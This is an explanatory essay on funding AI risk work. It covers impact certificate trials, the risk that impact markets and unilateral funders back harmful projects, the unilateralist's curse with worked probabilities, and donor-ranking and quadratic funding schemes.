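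A far bigger sale took place in May 2021, when Noora Health, a charity that teaches mothers of newborns in South Asia, auctioned a digital token that resembled an impact certificate. The reference page *Certificate of impact* reports that the investor Paul Graham won with a cryptocurrency bid worth about $5.23 million. Graham had supported the charity for years, so the sale was probably closer to an unusual donation than to a market transaction.

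The 2023 mini-grants were the first full test with investors, and the only one with complete results. Alexander promised to spend at least $20,000, and five judges later valued each project. By their median valuations, one of the 18 projects made money. It was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Its teacher, Max Morawski, expected about ten students and got 60. The project's only investor turned $300 into $7,500. Morawski received none of the $7,500 because he had sold the investor the entire project, but Alexander invited him to claim other expenses.

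Alexander and Austin Chen, of Manifund, then added $10,000 to their offers for OPTIC and for Manifolio, a calculator for bets on Manifold, which made those two projects profitable as well. This brought the total to $31,125. At least $4,300 of it belonged to their founders, so the investors as a group lost at least 19%. Without the extra $10,000, they would have lost at least 36%.

The largest investment, $8,000, went to subsidise betting on another prediction market, and the judges struggled to see why anyone needed this. A relative of the founder supplied most of the money, so it is weak evidence of how outside investors choose. Nobody backed the Base Rate Times, a news site built on forecasts, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway, and the organisers valued it at $6,000, which would have been among the best results of the round. Astral Codex Ten points out that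 an ordinary grant for his costs would have avoided the problem. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, mainly because he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices, even though investors were supposed to predict what the two of them would want.

Manifund tried several fixes in the Manifold Community Fund, which paid for projects useful to Manifold's users. Manifund's *Manifold Community Fund* explains that Manifold would make a monthly offer for every project, so that investors always had a minimum price to sell at. Nobody accepted an offer until the last month, because the offers covered only work already done and the holders expected more work to follow. An automatic trading system let people buy and sell at any time, but not bet against a project they didn't own, and every certificate ended up overpriced. The best projects had raised nothing in advance, and Manifund concluded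 that a simple prize would have worked just as well. The ChinaTalk contest attracted no investors.

The Astral Codex Ten market of 2024 was the most ambitious attempt, because it had five possible buyers: the next round of Alexander's own grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, and two other effective altruism funds. All agreed to judge a finished project as if it were a new application that was certain to succeed. But Alexander had already given $1.35 million to the 33 applications he liked best, so investors chose from the rest. About 140 of those applicants were interested and eligible, but only 44 had signed the papers and appeared on the site by March 2024.

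Investors eventually put about $50,000 into 12 projects, at prices that valued the projects at about $200,000 in total. Investors would therefore break even only if the buyers paid around $200,000 for work that Alexander had declined to fund. About a third of the invested money came from a donor who, when interest proved low, gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest, plus $5,000 more to one who had written especially thoughtful comments. Any returns were to stay in charitable accounts, so successful investors could only donate their gains.

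### Testing the claimed gains

Supporters argue that it is easier to judge whether a project has succeeded than to predict whether it will. This is partly true, because much of the uncertainty about a project is whether it will happen at all. Austin Chen, in *Austin's Scores*, says that much of his judging in the 2023 trial came down to whether people had delivered what they said they would. He was fairly comfortable ranking the projects, all in a field he knew. He had much less confidence in the dollar values, and thought someone could persuade him to halve or double any of them. He also noticed that he was relying on how much money and time had gone into each project, which pushes prices towards cost and removes the investor's reward for backing a project that seemed unlikely to succeed.

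The other judges' valuations were no more consistent. Alexander sketched a calculation that valued Morawski's course at $100,000, assuming a few students would become lifelong donors or take up useful careers, but most judges chose figures between $5,000 and $10,000. Four judges put low values on a scheme to sell certificates for investigative journalism in India. The fifth valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the others gave all 18 projects together. The scheme was unfinished, so the judges were again guessing about the future. Alexander let the certificate holders choose between the median valuation of $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if the scheme worked. Waiting was worthwhile only if they thought the chance of getting the full amount was above 10%.

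More time doesn't necessarily make impact easier to measure. In 2025 Alexander reviewed his ordinary grants, some more than three years old, in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*. He knew that one grant had produced a published survey on the ethics of deliberately infecting volunteers in medical trials, but he still couldn't measure the survey's effect. He also notes that an AI safety law is only an intermediate result unless it prevents a catastrophe. Gitcoin's *Greenpill Hypercerts Experiment* describes the same problem in a trial outside AI. The organisers could issue the certificates, but they had no good way to compare a meetup in Nairobi with a workshop for developers in Berlin.

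Another supposed advantage of impact certificates is that they move the risk of failure to people willing to bear it. That would help a cautious funder, or one whose rules forbid speculative grants. It matters much less in AI safety, where the biggest funder can absorb a $20,000 loss far more easily than a private investor can, and so has no reason to pay someone else to take the risk. The AI Safety GiveWiki, a donor platform that began as an impact market, largely accepts this in its FAQ. It recommends certificates for small projects by unknown people, where the main benefit to the funder is saving time.

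A third claim is that the market rewards good forecasters, who then have more money to invest. Chen's impression was that investors in the 2023 trial, himself included, were not very good at picking winners. Three of the 18 projects (17%) were profitable, compared with the rate of about 35% that Alexander gives for venture capital. The sample is too small to show whether the successful investors were skilled or lucky, and a market would need many rounds to separate the two.

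The boldest estimate comes from Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of the GiveWiki. Her model suggests that impact markets are unlikely to be less than 60 times or more than 11,000 times as efficient as existing funding. It multiplies six factors:

- 1 to 20 for extra early money from investors
- 1 to 3 for investors who overcome language barriers
- 1 to 10 for investors who know people in different social circles
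- 1 to 10 for economies of scale, such as one server rack shared by all of an investor's projects
- 1 to 5 for a larger pool of talent
- 1 to 10 for the research that funders' staff could do with the time they save

Multiplying together the geometric means of each range's lowest and highest values gives about 550. The product can be this large without any single factor being very large.

The factor for extra money has the widest range, and it is based on prize contests that drew investments of up to 50 times the prize. In the 2023 trial, investors put in only about 1.1 times what the buyers paid out. Using that figure instead of the middle value reduces the model's estimate from 550 to about 130. The extra money also isn't free, since investors lose it and may give less elsewhere. The economies of scale seem far-fetched for people investing a few thousand dollars. Because every range begins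 at 1, the model can't produce a market that does worse than ordinary grants. If three factors were 1.2 and three were 0.8, the market would be about 12% worse.

Drescher raises several of these doubts herself. She thinks the range is probably biased upwards, accepts that a factor could turn out to be below 1, and doesn't greatly trust a model that produces big numbers so easily. It is still plausible that investors know about people and projects that funders don't. The case for regranting relies on the same idea, but a regrantor doesn't need a buyer.

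### How much of it was AI risk work

Impact certificates have funded very little AI risk work. None of the eight submissions in the first round of 2015 was described as AI work, and the 2023 mini-grants were for forecasting. Manifund also let people sell shares in their chances in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews contest, a competition for essays about AI risk, but Manifund had no official partnership with Open Philanthropy and received few entries. The 2024 market was open to some AI projects. Even if all its money had gone to AI risk, the total would have been about half of what each of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers commits on an average working day.

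In a December 2023 post, reproduced in an archive of the blog under *impact market*, Alexander says that earlier rounds deliberately avoided AI safety and effective altruism community building because of concern that certificates skew investors' incentives when a project could do severe harm. For 2024 he planned to screen out projects that could do severe harm, and buyers would be encouraged to refuse anything that had looked dangerous beforehand. He expected the remaining AI safety proposals to be more likely than others to end up on the market, because he found them hard to judge and had possible conflicts of interest. The policy on community building can't have been very strict in 2023, when Morawski's course produced the best return of the round.

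### Why buyers have been scarce

A retroactive funder pays for work that already exists, so paying $100,000 buys no additional research on that project. The benefit is that investors will trust the next promise, but every other funder who might want to use the market gets that benefit without paying. Each funder would therefore rather let someone else build that trust. Drescher calls one version of this the "Retrofunder's Dilemma", in which each funder sets narrow rules to avoid paying for work that another might reward, and the most obviously good projects get nothing from anyone. A funder worried about the next few years of AI development has another reason not to pay, because the same $100,000 could start new work now.

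Buyers can make their promises more believable by putting money in escrow or starting with small prizes and building a record. Alexander relied on his reputation in Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, pointing to his earlier grants as evidence that he paid what he had promised. But an honest buyer can still run out of money. After months of approaching funders, Drescher's group found two who were interested, one of them Alexander, and both lost most of their funding when the FTX Future Fund failed. The Long-Term Future Fund had agreed to consider purchases from the 2024 market in 2025, but its giving fell sharply that year and it has since closed.

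Judging results also takes the staff time that certificates are supposed to save. During the Manifold Community Fund, fewer Manifold staff took part in the evaluations each month, and the last set came a month late. Drescher's group also ran into legal costs. It concluded that in the United States only accredited investors, meaning people above certain levels of income or wealth, could trade certificates with each other. Working out the rules for that one country could easily cost more than $100,000 in legal fees, which is more than investors put into the 2023 and 2024 trials combined.

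Buyers, investors and founders also depend on each other. Founders won't define their projects carefully and divide the credit unless they are likely to get money, investors won't offer money without a likely buyer, and a buyer has little to gain from a market of a dozen small projects. After its first year, Manifund described certificates as "working as intended, but not yet hitting product/market fit". By spring 2024 it was less enthusiastic, having found no case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

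Certificates seem to have largely gone out of use in this field since then. In June 2026 Manifund's website still listed rounds it had run through an impact market, but none of the titles named 2025 or 2026, and Alexander's 2025 grants appeared elsewhere on the page. The share arithmetic that Manifund applied to Timaeus in 2026 borrows the idea without any certificates or buyers. The most similar working scheme is probably the Survival and Flourishing Fund's repayment of speculation grants. The speculator who funds a project first makes no profit, but the buyer already exists, has money set aside and was going to evaluate the project anyway.

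## The risk of funding harmful projects

A grant meant to reduce the risk from AI can end up increasing it, whereas a failed grant to a malaria charity usually loses only the donor's money. Two arguments suggest that some newer funding mechanisms make harmful grants more likely. The first is that owners of impact certificates profit if a project succeeds but lose no more if it does harm than if it simply fails. The second is the unilateralist's curse, which applies when any one of several people can fund a project alone.

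### How work on AI risk can do harm

A safety researcher who studies how language models reason may discover a way to make them reason better. AI companies can use the discovery at once, whether or not anyone knows how to make the stronger models safe. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that anyone who takes the danger seriously should ask for much stronger evidence before speeding up AI. It rejects two common defences of such work as too weak: that someone else would soon have done it anyway, and that it is better to reveal what existing systems can do gradually than to let hidden abilities surprise everyone later. The first defence has some force, since a discovery made a month before others would have made it speeds up AI by at most a month. But a researcher who wants to publish may be biased when estimating how long others would have taken.

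Some information is dangerous in itself. A list of the riskiest current virology experiments, written to get them stopped, would also help someone who wanted to start a pandemic. Campaigns can do harm by giving people a bad first impression of an important issue. *It's not that hard to see when a project was at risk* mentions this risk for both outreach and regulation advocacy. If a clumsy campaigner is the first person to talk to a politician about AI risk, better-prepared campaigners may find it harder to get a meeting.

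It can be hard to tell in advance whether a project will help or harm. Ofer, who co-wrote the 2022 argument against impact markets, thinks that most projects with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe also have a substantial chance of causing one. Drescher, whose group was building an impact market at the time, found this unusual because she can usually think of few ways that a piece of writing on these subjects could do damage. They may have had different projects in mind. Drescher seems right about most small grants, such as the $600 Manifund gave to help someone present a poster. Ofer's view is more plausible for projects like founding an AI company or running a national campaign.

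### Certificates that can't fall below zero

In *Impact Markets* (2022), Scott Alexander explains that investors in impact certificates risk only their own money and are "properly incentivized" to pick good projects. Ofer and Owen (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, dispute this. Their argument has five steps:

1. If a project does good, a retroactive funder buys the certificates and the investors profit.
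2. If it does harm, the certificates are worth nothing, the same as if it had achieved nothing.
3. Investors who want a profit therefore consider the chance of success and the likely price, but have no financial reason to care how bad a failure would be.
4. A project can therefore attract investors even if everyone, including the investors, expects it to do more harm than good.
5. Many projects for reducing existential risk could also do serious accidental harm, so this matters more here than in most charity.

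Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $100,000 worth of good or $300,000 worth of harm. On average it does $100,000 of harm. An investor who pays $20,000 for all the project's impact certificates can sell them for $100,000 half the time and for nothing the other half, for an average profit of $30,000. Leaving aside its cost, the project is worth doing only if its chance of success is above 75%, but the investor profits on average if that chance is above 20%. The investor's expected profit would be the same if the possible harm were $300 million.

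Letting traders bet against the certificates, as they can with shares they think are overpriced, wouldn't help. The certificates are worth $50,000 on average, so anyone who bets on a lower price should expect to lose money.

The third step is the easiest to question, because people who invest in charitable projects presumably care about more than profit. Ofer and Owen reply that even well-meaning people deceive themselves when a lot of money is at stake. They worry about the founders of impact markets for the same reason. Someone who sets up a successful market could sell certificates for that work, but wouldn't have to pay for the damage if the market turned out badly. Ofer and Owen therefore want donors to fund the work of setting up impact markets only in advance.

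Resale adds another difficulty because the price of a certificate depends on the most generous buyer who might ever appear. If investors saw a 10% chance that someone would eventually pay $1 billion for certificates in OpenAI, those certificates would be worth about $100 million now, even if everyone currently in the market thought that founding OpenAI was a mistake. Careful funders can't lower the price much by refusing to buy. Drescher doubted that many investors would put in large sums in the hope of an unknown future buyer. Trials of impact certificates support her view, because investors were hesitant even when the buyers had named themselves. But Ofer was asking about a future in which funders spend billions this way, and the trials are weak evidence about that.

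### Possible remedies

Drescher had already proposed that retroactive funders value a project at either its expected value before it started or the value of its result, whichever is lower. In the example, the expected value is negative, so a funder who followed this rule would pay nothing even if the project succeeded.

Applied literally, the rule would also stop investors from backing worthwhile projects that are unlikely to succeed. A $20,000 project with a 25% chance of doing $100,000 worth of good has an expected value of $25,000. If a funder will pay no more than that for a success, the certificates are worth only $6,250 on average, and no investor would cover the $20,000 cost. It would be better to pay full value for successes that had looked worthwhile in advance and refuse to pay for any that had looked harmful, which is close to what Alexander planned for his 2024 market.

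Either version depends on buyers knowing the rule and following it, and Ofer and Owen expect many to prefer buying results they like. They also expect hindsight bias, because a gamble that paid off tends to look safer than it was. A supporter of impact markets replied that investors would have to be irrational to expect rewards for bad bets that happened to succeed. *It's not that hard to see when a project was at risk* answers that this expectation could be quite rational if anyone can become a buyer. In the example, a 40% chance of finding a careless buyer is enough for the investor to break even.

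The commenter Harsimony suggested requiring a deposit from investors, which the retroactive funder would destroy if the project proved harmful. The investor in the example has an expected profit of $30,000 and an even chance of losing the deposit, so any deposit above $60,000 would make the project unprofitable. A deposit of $300,000 would make the investor bear the full harm. But someone has to estimate the possible harm in advance to set the right amount, and certificates are meant to save funders that work. Large deposits also exclude good projects whose backers have little cash, and no deposit could cover the harm of human extinction.

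Another commenter expected traders to move to a rival exchange that didn't ask for deposits. This seems less of a problem, because the certificates ultimately need a charitable buyer, and a careful buyer could refuse to buy on that exchange.

Compulsory insurance would leave the estimate to insurers, who would pay for any harm that a trusted panel found afterwards. A fair premium in the example would be $150,000, far more than the investor could hope to make. The insurance would have to start before the project, since a policy bought after a success would cost nothing, but few founders know by then that they will want to sell certificates. Investors would also look for the cheapest policy, probably from the insurer that most underestimated the danger. Insurers who underestimate the risk of house fires lose money and either learn from it or go out of business, but they can't learn this way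 about a catastrophe that has never happened before.

Drescher's group relied mainly on control of its own website. It could hide or delete certificates, cap their value, limit how often people resold them, or shut the site down. Limits on resale make it harder to speculate on unknown future buyers, but the investor in the example only needs to sell once. Screening deals with harmful projects more directly, but it requires someone to judge each project in advance, as a foundation does, and investors have a financial reason to hope the screener misses something. Public criticism could help the screener, though Ofer thinks people in this community usually avoid criticising each other's work in public. They are sometimes right to avoid it, because a warning about a dangerous experiment can draw attention to the experiment.

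Screening is probably the most practical of these remedies for a small market with a few known buyers, but none of them would work well in a market that nobody controls.

### Whether prizes, companies and grants have the same fault

Drescher regards an impact market as a kind of prize contest, and points out that prizes don't routinely cause catastrophes. Anyone with money and a large following can already offer a reward for something dangerous. She compared her marketplace to a bazaar whose owner worries about stolen goods: once security is strict enough, thieves will sell elsewhere, and the bazaar no longer adds to theft. Ofer replied that there was no large source of retroactive funding for existential risk work, so people who joined a new market wouldn't otherwise have done the same thing elsewhere.

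Company shares can't fall below zero either, and a commenter on Ofer and Owen's post argued that it was unfair to demand special safeguards from impact markets when ordinary investors already profit from risky companies, and when the final buyers of certificates at least want to do good. The reply was that a startup usually grows if its product works and stops if it doesn't, and that people can sue if it harms them. Publishing dangerous information does lasting damage even if the project never grows. Impact markets could also fund things that no company can sell, such as an aggressive recruitment campaign for a movement.

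Foundations don't pay for the harm their grants cause, and a single careless funder can already support a project that everyone else thinks is bad. But a grantmaker who wants to do good will work out that the project in the example does $100,000 of harm on average and turn it down, while a profit-seeking investor can do the same calculation and fund it anyway. Ofer imagined a funder that sets aside $10 million to buy certificates in five years. If the funder made grants instead, the money would go to projects it expected to do good, but through the market some of it may go to projects that every careful funder has refused.

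This argument about incentives is convincing, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be. When one commenter asked whether the costs of impact markets exceeded the benefits, the reply repeated the reasons the costs might be large but didn't compare them with the benefits. Ofer and Owen said they weren't confident that launching a market would do more harm than good. After about nine months of thinking mostly about the dangers, Drescher's group still believed impact markets were the most useful thing it could work on.

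The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants have a mild version of the same problem. A speculator gets the money back if the recommenders approve of the project, and loses no more on a harmful grant than on a useless one. But speculators don't profit personally, and the recommenders usually decide before the project's results are known.

### The unilateralist's curse

A funder who has no interest in profit can still fund a harmful project. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which everyone wants to do good and each member can act without the others. If they disagree about whether a project is worthwhile, the most optimistic member decides whether it goes ahead. The larger the group, the more likely it is that at least one member has badly overestimated the project's value.

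The idea comes from auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction has probably paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

Suppose a project has a true value of −1, and each judge's estimate has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge approves the project if the error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that ten independent judges all reject it is about 0.841^10, or 18%, so at least one approves it 82% of the time. In general, the probability that at least one judge approves is 1 − F(−V)^N, where V is the project's value, N is the number of judges and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. For this project, it is about 50% with four judges and 98% with 22, the number of regrantors on Manifund's dashboard by mid-2026.

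The 98% figure assumes that all 22 regrantors study the project independently and would fund anything they thought was better than nothing. In practice, most of them never look at a given project, and those who do have limited budgets and other uses for the money. The curse is therefore weaker than that figure implies, although it gets worse as donors recruit more regrantors.

Nobody in this example is greedy, and the judges are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But the curse depends on disagreement. If all ten judges knew the true value was −1, none would approve the project, whereas a profit-seeking investor might still buy certificates in it.

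A donor lottery protects its entrants from the unilateralist's curse, at least for the money in the pot. Bostrom and colleagues note that a group could solve the problem by giving the decision to one arbitrary member, such as the tallest. The lottery picks that member at random, so the harmful project would go before one judge with a 16% chance of approving it, instead of ten judges who each have that chance.

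### Vetoes, second opinions and shared notes

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person then decides. The table uses the same assumptions as before, with ten independent judges, and adds a good project worth +1.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge can fund it | 82% | Almost 100% |
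| Two must approve | 49% | Almost 100% |
| Three must approve | 20% | Almost 100% |
| Six must approve | 0.2% | 99% |
| Any one judge can veto it | Almost 0% | 18% |

In the table, a majority vote comes close to ideal and giving everyone a veto does very badly, but these results assume that ten equally well-informed people have time to study each project. Regranting is meant for cases where one person knows something the others don't. If the other nine know nothing about the applicant, their votes add very little information, and a majority rule will block many of the projects that regranting is supposed to find.

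A single independent check, like the one the FTX Future Fund's staff made on each regrant, is more realistic. Suppose a staff member with the same typical error as the judges blocks every project that seems to have negative value. The harmful project's chance of being funded falls from 82% to 13%, but the good project's chance also falls, to 84%. If the staff member blocks only projects that seem worse than −1, the harmful project's chance is 41% and the good project's is 98%. A strict check makes sense for work that could do irreversible damage, but it would mostly waste time on a small travel grant.

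Regrantors can also be more cautious without consulting anyone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high each judge's standard should be when projects are as likely to be harmful as beneficial and most have a value close to zero. With two judges, each should approve a project only if it seems to be worth at least 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. At that threshold, the harmful project's chance of being funded with four judges falls from 50% to 9%, while the good project still has a 94% chance. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that people who allow for their own fallibility can largely avoid the curse, and that it isn't a flaw in collective action as such.

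To do this well, a regrantor needs some idea of how many others have considered the project. Four informed rejections are a strong warning, but four people not funding an application they never opened is no evidence against it. Private notes between funders would help distinguish these cases and could also reveal facts that change someone's mind.

If ten judges averaged their estimates, the typical error would fall from 1 to about 0.32, and they would approve the harmful project less than once in a thousand times. This only works if they first form their opinions separately. If nine of them copy the first, the chance of approval is 16%, which is better than 82%, but nobody corrects the first judge's mistake. Consultation also takes time, people may still disagree, and sometimes the information is too dangerous to share.

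Ofer and Owen applied the same reasoning to impact markets themselves, and said that nobody should launch one without at least a weak consensus in the effective altruism community. Drescher's group had already launched, and didn't know how to measure such a consensus. It agreed to consult several prominent people, set up a working group on the risks, and not run another contest the following month. This was a reasonable compromise, but a rule requiring consensus is hard to apply when nobody has decided whose agreement counts.

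Caution can block some good ideas, because they look bad to most people at first. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They accept that a rule against acting alone might have done more harm than good over the course of history, which *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats as an important concession. But Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successful rebels better than the failures, and that the curse could have been useful in the past simply because other pressures made people too reluctant to act alone.

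Funders of AI risk work are short of time and often wait for someone else to pay first, so letting individuals fund projects on their own may bring the number of ordinary projects closer to the right level. This argument is much weaker for projects that could do serious and permanent harm, since other funders may have held back mainly because of the danger.

### Public goods that speed up AI

Even a market that avoided obviously dangerous projects might speed up AI. Many people benefit from public goods such as software and published knowledge, but their producers often can't charge for them. A market that paid for such work would probably lead to more of it, and some of it would make AI easier to build. Someone developing an impact certificate market raised this concern in *Would (myopic) general public good producers significantly accelerate the development of AGI?*, where "myopic" means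 paying too little attention to the long term. The writer was prepared to consider abandoning the project, but thought better safeguards against long-term harm were the more likely answer.

The writer's collaborators replied that companies already seemed to be releasing the code and research that AI developers needed, so extra funding would change little. But outsiders can't see what companies keep to themselves, and companies may have no reason to build some useful tools. The concern seems stronger for general AI software than for research that is useful only for safety, and it also applies to grants and prizes for open-source tools. The certificate trials were far too small to affect the pace of AI development, so the concern is a reason to be careful about what a larger market would pay for.

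### The record of harm

Bostrom and colleagues' clearest example is from 1859, when Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits on his land in Australia. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. They also mention the *Progressive*, an American magazine that worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, but think it may be too early to say whether that did more harm than good. Neither case involved a charitable grant.

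A commenter on Ofer and Owen's post asked for real examples of the unilateralist's curse involving people who were trying to do good, and complained that this sort of reasoning had held back innovation in effective altruism. The answers were weak. Ofer suggested that COVID-19 might be one, if it escaped from a laboratory during research on preventing pandemics, but that is a guess about a disputed event. Someone else described pitching effective altruism to a billionaire in 2015 and perhaps putting him off. Ofer pointed out that this would be an example only if several people had been in a position to make the same pitch.

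It is similarly hard to find a documented case in which a lottery grant, a regrant, an S-process grant or an impact certificate made an AI catastrophe more likely. This is only mildly reassuring, because a grant that sped up AI research by a few weeks would leave little evidence, and neither the funder nor the recipient would have much reason to look for it. Ofer doubts that anyone can reliably say whether founding OpenAI or Anthropic was good or bad overall, and the effects of a $50,000 grant are much harder to trace. The certificate trials provide even less evidence, because very little of their money went to AI risk work.

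## Crowdsourced project evaluation

Crowdsourced evaluation rates projects by combining the donations, votes or reviews of many people instead of relying on a fixed staff or panel. A lone enthusiast is more likely to fund a harmful project than several people who judge it separately and average their estimates, and crowdsourcing extends this averaging to much larger groups. The AI Safety GiveWiki ranked projects by who had donated to them. Manifund gave members of the effective altruism community small budgets and used their choices as votes on a matching fund. The public database grantmaking.ai, which Brooks announced in 2026, collects written reviews and comments on applications.

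### When a crowd beats an expert

Suppose each member of a group has a 60% chance of correctly judging whether a project is worth funding. The majority of 11 such people is right 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. An expert who is right 80% of the time would therefore be more accurate than the group of 11 but less accurate than the group of 101. Larger groups can also amplify shared errors. If each member has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because they all find the same bad idea attractive, the majority of 101 is right 2% of the time.

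These figures assume that people's errors are independent. If each person's estimate has a typical error of σ, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the average of N estimates has a typical error of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N). With σ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten estimates has a typical error of 0.74, compared with 0.32 if the errors were independent. With a hundred estimates it is 0.71, about the same as for two independent estimates. People who donate to AI safety read the same forums, go to the same conferences and watch the same large funders, so the average of a few hundred of their estimates may be no more accurate than the average of far fewer independent ones.

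The rule for combining opinions can also waste what people know. A simple average gives someone who has only seen a project's name as much weight as someone who has worked with its founder. Weighting people by how much they donate gives the richest the most influence. A good rule would give more weight to people who have been right before, as the GiveWiki tried to do.

### Ranking projects by their donors

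Drescher designed the GiveWiki around the observation that some donors know far more than others. Some earn high salaries in unrelated jobs and can spend a few hours a year choosing charities. Others work in AI safety and pick up useful information all day. Drescher guessed that the second group could spend a thousand times as long on relevant research. The busy donors could copy the well-informed ones if they knew whom to copy.

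The site identified good donors as follows:

1. Donors register their past donations, with the date and amount of each. The charity gets a notice and can veto a false entry.
2. Once a project has produced something, evaluators give it credits for how much good it has done.
3. Each of the project's donors earns a donor score, which is higher if the project earned more credits and if the donation was large or early.
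4. The site ranks the donors by score. A donor's rank determines how much weight their donations to other projects carry.
5. Each project gets a support score, which adds up the donations to it, adjusted for their size, their earliness and the donors' ranks. The projects with the highest support scores become the recommendations.

Drescher (2023), in *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, describes an example with two imaginary projects, which the evaluators score at 200 and 100. Alex gives to the better project on the first day, Avery gives on the second, and Ash gives a much larger sum on the third. Ash ranks first among the donors and Alex second. If Alex then gives to a new project, that project's support score rises before any evaluator has looked at it.

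The GiveWiki used ranks in the fourth step because raw scores would have let a few rich donors decide the results. In late 2023 it had 92 donors with a score above zero. If the lowest-ranked donor counted as 1, the highest counted as 92, even if the highest had given thousands of times as much money. Drescher reasoned that wealth is much more unequal than expertise. Giving credit for early donations was also sensible, because it rewards donors who find a project themselves over those who follow others. The form for registering a donation included a question about who had recommended the project, so the site could in principle identify some of the followers.

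### The GiveWiki's 2023 recommendations

By December 2023 the GiveWiki had data on 220 donors and 88 projects. Its top three projects were FAR AI, which does technical safety research; the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on international policy in Geneva; and the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make future AI systems act in people's interests. That autumn about 50 donors, with combined annual budgets of $614,401, expressed non-binding interest in using the recommendations, and the total soon passed $700,000. The GiveWiki told people who registered their donations that they would probably influence less than 10% of the sum.

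Only 36 donors supplied their own records. The rest of the data came from public sources, including the grants of Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the FTX Future Fund. The three highest-ranked donors were Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. A small donor who followed the top recommendations was therefore mostly following the large funders, which had already funded those projects. This defeats much of the purpose, since a small donor can probably do the most good by finding projects that large funders have missed.

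Drescher acknowledged this and suggested some less orthodox choices, including Pour Demain, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Each had a support score of 209, compared with 212 or 213 for the top three. Open Philanthropy accounted for 29% of the influence on the Center on Long-Term Risk's score, Tallinn for 10%, and seven other donors for the rest. That looks more like the pooled knowledge the GiveWiki was meant to gather, though seven is still a small number of donors.

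The first 22 projects all scored between 186 and 213, and then the scores fell sharply. A reader asked whether some important donor had supported the first 22 and none of the others. Drescher checked the projects on either side of the drop and attributed it to a rule against domination by one donor, which excluded a donor's support for a project if that donor had more than 90% of the influence on its score. Suppose the top donor supplies 91 points of a project's support and everyone else supplies 9. The project scores only 9. If one more person registers a donation worth 2 points, the top donor's share falls to 89%, and the score jumps to 102.

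A low score usually meant that few people had registered donations, and gave little evidence about the project's quality. The rule was also easy to exploit, because a founder whose project was just above the limit needed only one friend to make a small, genuine donation. Limiting each donor's influence gradually would have avoided the abrupt cutoff.

The scores were also based on few evaluations. For the third round, which finished in November 2023, the GiveWiki recruited ten outside evaluators, some of whom didn't have time. It had planned for them to score individual papers, videos and events. After eight weeks, only two of these had more than two evaluations. Two organisations scored far above the rest, but each score relied on the judgment of only one or two people. Drescher attributed their lead largely to the optimiser's curse, which is that the highest of many uncertain estimates is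 probably too high. One evaluator had estimated that a social event at an AI conference did about 300 times as much good as a video the group was using for comparison.

The GiveWiki dropped those scores and relied on the credits that evaluators had given to whole projects. FAR AI came first with 1,768 credits, AI Safety Events second with 1,457, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute last of 21 with 96. But AI Safety Events didn't make the top recommendations, because too few of its donors had registered. The Simon Institute tied for first in the recommendations, although it came ninth on credits. Donation records affected the recommendations more than the evaluators' opinions did.

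The credits also ignored cost. Drescher argued that donors to an overpriced project had already been penalized for their mistake, because they had less money left for better ones. That may be fair when scoring donors, but it doesn't help someone deciding where to give next. Two projects that did equal good would earn the same credits even if one cost ten times as much, though a new donor should prefer the cheaper one. The site also had no way to account for how much more money a project could use, and told donors to check for themselves that a project was still raising money.

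The evaluators' written comments were often more informative than their numbers. One evaluator worried that a paper about training AI systems to write better code had done harm by helping to make AI more capable. Another thought a well-regarded list of AI safety links was out of date. Readers could act on these comments without knowing how the scores were calculated.

Hardly anyone seems to have used the recommendations. Drescher contacted more than 500 people in a year, and about 50 expressed interest. Five of those answered a feedback survey, and none had used the platform. Drescher thought AI safety had too few donors, and that they could easily find good projects among people they knew. In April 2024, Drescher announced in *GiveWiki and the Markets of Impact* that the site was open to all causes again, after about nine months focused on AI safety. The scheme barely tested whether following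 successful donors leads to better grants. It would be better suited to an influx of newly rich AI company staff, though many of them will also know people in the field.

### Quadratic funding

Donors vote for projects with their own money, and matching funds let small donors' votes move larger sums. In quadratic funding, the amount a project gets depends on the formula (Σ√c)², where c is each person's contribution. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and the formula gives $10,000. If one person gives the whole $100, the square root is 10, and the formula gives $100.

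In the textbook version, the formula gives a project's total funding, so the matching pool would add $9,900 to the first project and nothing to the second. Real pools are limited, so organisers usually divide a fixed sum in proportion to the results. The table shows how a $9,000 pool would be split among three projects that each raised $1,000.

| Project | Donors | (Σ√c)² | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
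| Mentoring scheme | 40 who gave $25 | 40,000 | $8,000 |
| Research group | 4 who gave $250 | 4,000 | $800 |
| Independent researcher | 1 who gave $1,000 | 1,000 | $200 |

The square roots come from an argument about public goods. People tend to give too little to something that benefits everyone, because each person ignores the benefit to others. Let S be the sum of the square roots of the contributions, so that the project's funding is S². One more dollar from someone who has given c raises the funding by S/√c dollars. A donor who thinks only of their own benefit keeps giving until another dollar of funding is worth √c/S dollars to them. Across all donors, these values add up to S/S, or 1, so the last dollar of funding is worth exactly one dollar to the donors as a group, and spending should stop there.

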